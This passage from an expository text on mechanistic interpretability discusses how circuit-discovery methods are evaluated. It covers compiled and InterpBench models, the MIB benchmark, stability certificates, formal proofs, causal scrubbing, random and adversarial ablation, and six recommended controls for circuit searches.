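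Strangely, replacing the entire model's activations with values from altered prompts did less damage on IOI and the year task than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not, by itself, a reliable measure of the circuit's quality.

### Models with known answers

The compiled circuits are useful for checking the tests themselves, because if a circuit that implements a known program had failed, the fault would probably have been in the test. For discovery methods, compiled models are an easier test than ordinary ones, since they contain little besides the program. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known circuits. These are somewhat closer to ordinary models because they are trained by gradient descent, with extra objectives that make them follow a chosen algorithm.

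Exhaustive enumeration of the circuits in the XOR network lets a researcher see that a search returned one of 85 perfect circuits. A benchmark that accepted only one circuit would not show this. The models with a copying rule and a memorised table are useful because they learned both rules through ordinary training, and the right answer is known for groups of components, though not for individual edges.

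If a discovery method fails on such a model, that is strong evidence against the method. Success is weaker evidence in its favour, because the designers usually give the model one mechanism per task, while a pretrained model may have several.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare discovery methods on the same models and tasks. For its circuit track, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for each part of the model. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and calculates the area under the resulting curve. A method scores well if its circuits become faithful while they are still small. Researchers can develop methods on a public test set, but the official results come from a private one, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

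*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out parts whose contributions were unstable. Both approaches should reduce noise in the scores, which fits the variance results. They would not correct an error that all the methods share, such as a low score for a part in a saturated attention head.

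The area under the curve also doesn't show how well a method performs at a particular circuit size. Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, but on their copying task, EAP-IG did badly at the circuit sizes ACDC had found. In models above 160 million parameters, it recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so its top edges may not connect into a working route until the circuit is much larger. In the five models, it needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

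### Stability certificates and formal proofs

Bootstrapping measures how much a circuit varied across the samples drawn. A stability certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a limited change to the prompts can't alter the result.

Voting can provide such a guarantee. Suppose we have 1,000 prompts, and we run a search on many random samples of 50, drawn with replacement. We keep a part if more than half of the runs select it. If someone then replaces five of the prompts, the probability that a sample avoids all five is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the change can affect at most 22% of the possible samples. If 80% of them had selected the part, at least 58% still do, and the part stays in the circuit whichever five prompts changed. A part selected by 60% could fall to 38%, so we can't certify it.

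This guarantees only that the search is consistent. If saturation gives an important part a gradient score of zero, the search will leave that part out on every sample, and the certificate will apply to a mistaken result. Replacing five prompts in a thousand is also a much smaller change than moving to a new sentence template.

Formal verification can instead cover every input within a specified range. Suppose a part's value always stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and is added directly to the network's output. Setting it to zero can't change the result by more than 0.1 on any of those inputs, including untested ones. Verification software tracks such ranges through a network layer by layer. Approximate ranges tend to widen with each layer, and exact ones quickly become too slow to compute as networks grow, so proofs are most practical for small networks.

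A proof would rule out surprises like the pronoun shortcut if it covered same-gender prompts. But a proof about outputs can't establish which mechanism the full model uses. In the two-part model, B alone gives the right output for every possible input, so the proof would succeed for B even though A produces the output in the full model. Also proving that no part of the circuit can be removed wouldn't help, because B is its only part.

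### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a claim about what the parts of a model do. Researchers specify which feature of the prompt each part is supposed to respond to, then replace the part's activation with its value on a different prompt that has the same feature. If a part supposedly records the type of quotation mark, its value can come from any prompt with the same type. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, its value can come from any prompt at all. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

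In its standard form, the method chooses replacement prompts separately for different routes through the network. Choosing them separately is enough to identify the right part in the two-part model. Suppose someone claims that B copies the input and A is irrelevant. On the input 5, A's signal to the output might come from a prompt with the input 2, and its signal to B from a prompt with the input 3. B then outputs 5 − 3 = 2, and the total is 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 5, so the claim fails. If both signals had come from the same prompt, they would have cancelled and the total would have been 5.

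The claim that A copies the input and B is irrelevant passes the test. B outputs 0 on every normal run, so it contributes 0 whichever prompt its value comes from, and A outputs 5. The method therefore finds the component that produces the output, but it misses B's role as a spare.

A vague claim can also pass the test too easily. If someone claims that every part responds to every detail of the prompt, there is nothing left to swap, so the claim passes. The test is most useful for specific claims, but those are hard to meet, as Gao and colleagues found when they tried a similar standard.

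### Removing random or carefully chosen parts

Most faithfulness tests remove everything outside the circuit at once, so errors can cancel, as with the earlier pair of units that add 5 and subtract 5. If a researcher instead removes each unit independently with 50% probability, exactly one of the pair will be missing half the time, and the output will then shift by 5. This stochastic ablation shows that the units are active in the model but cancel each other on these prompts.

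Random removal often misses rare failures. If one combination in a thousand causes serious damage, 100 random tries will find it only about 10% of the time. An adversarial test searches for the combination, or the replacement prompt, that changes the output most. Wang and colleagues' greedy search was such a test, and it exposed gaps in the IOI circuit that random deletions had missed. Makou and colleagues also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

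The worst case may combine activations that never occur together on a real prompt, so a researcher has to check whether the failure is realistic. Neither kind of removal would expose the circuit made of B alone, because the total is the same with or without A.

### Six controls for a circuit search

Most of these tests need special models or a lot of computation. Pruning research also suggests simpler controls, which would fit into most circuit studies:

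1. Compare the circuit with random parts of equal size. Keep the number of parts in each layer the same, and make sure the random parts form connected routes if the circuit does. If they perform nearly as well, the particular choice of parts means little.
2. Run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. Allow it the same number of parts and the same amount of tuning. Masks can make random networks perform well, so the trained model's circuit should be clearly smaller or more accurate.
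3. Search for a nonsense task. Keep the prompts but change the right answers to ones the model would never give. The size of the resulting circuit shows how much the search can create through selection alone.
4. Repeat the search with several seeds and fresh samples of prompts. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Test each circuit on the other samples, and report the parts that come and go as well as the ones most runs select, since they may be alternative routes that the model really uses.
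5. Hold back whole types of prompt. Before testing, write down what the circuit implies for them, including any mistakes the full model should make. Fresh prompts from the same template can't separate two rules that agree on that template.
6. Compare each part's activations in the circuit and in the full model on the same prompts. Makou and colleagues found that the residual stream as a whole stayed very similar, with a median score of at least 0.93 out of 1, but an overall score can hide a single part that has changed its role. Checking the parts one by one would expose the circuit made of B alone, because B always outputs 0 in the full model.
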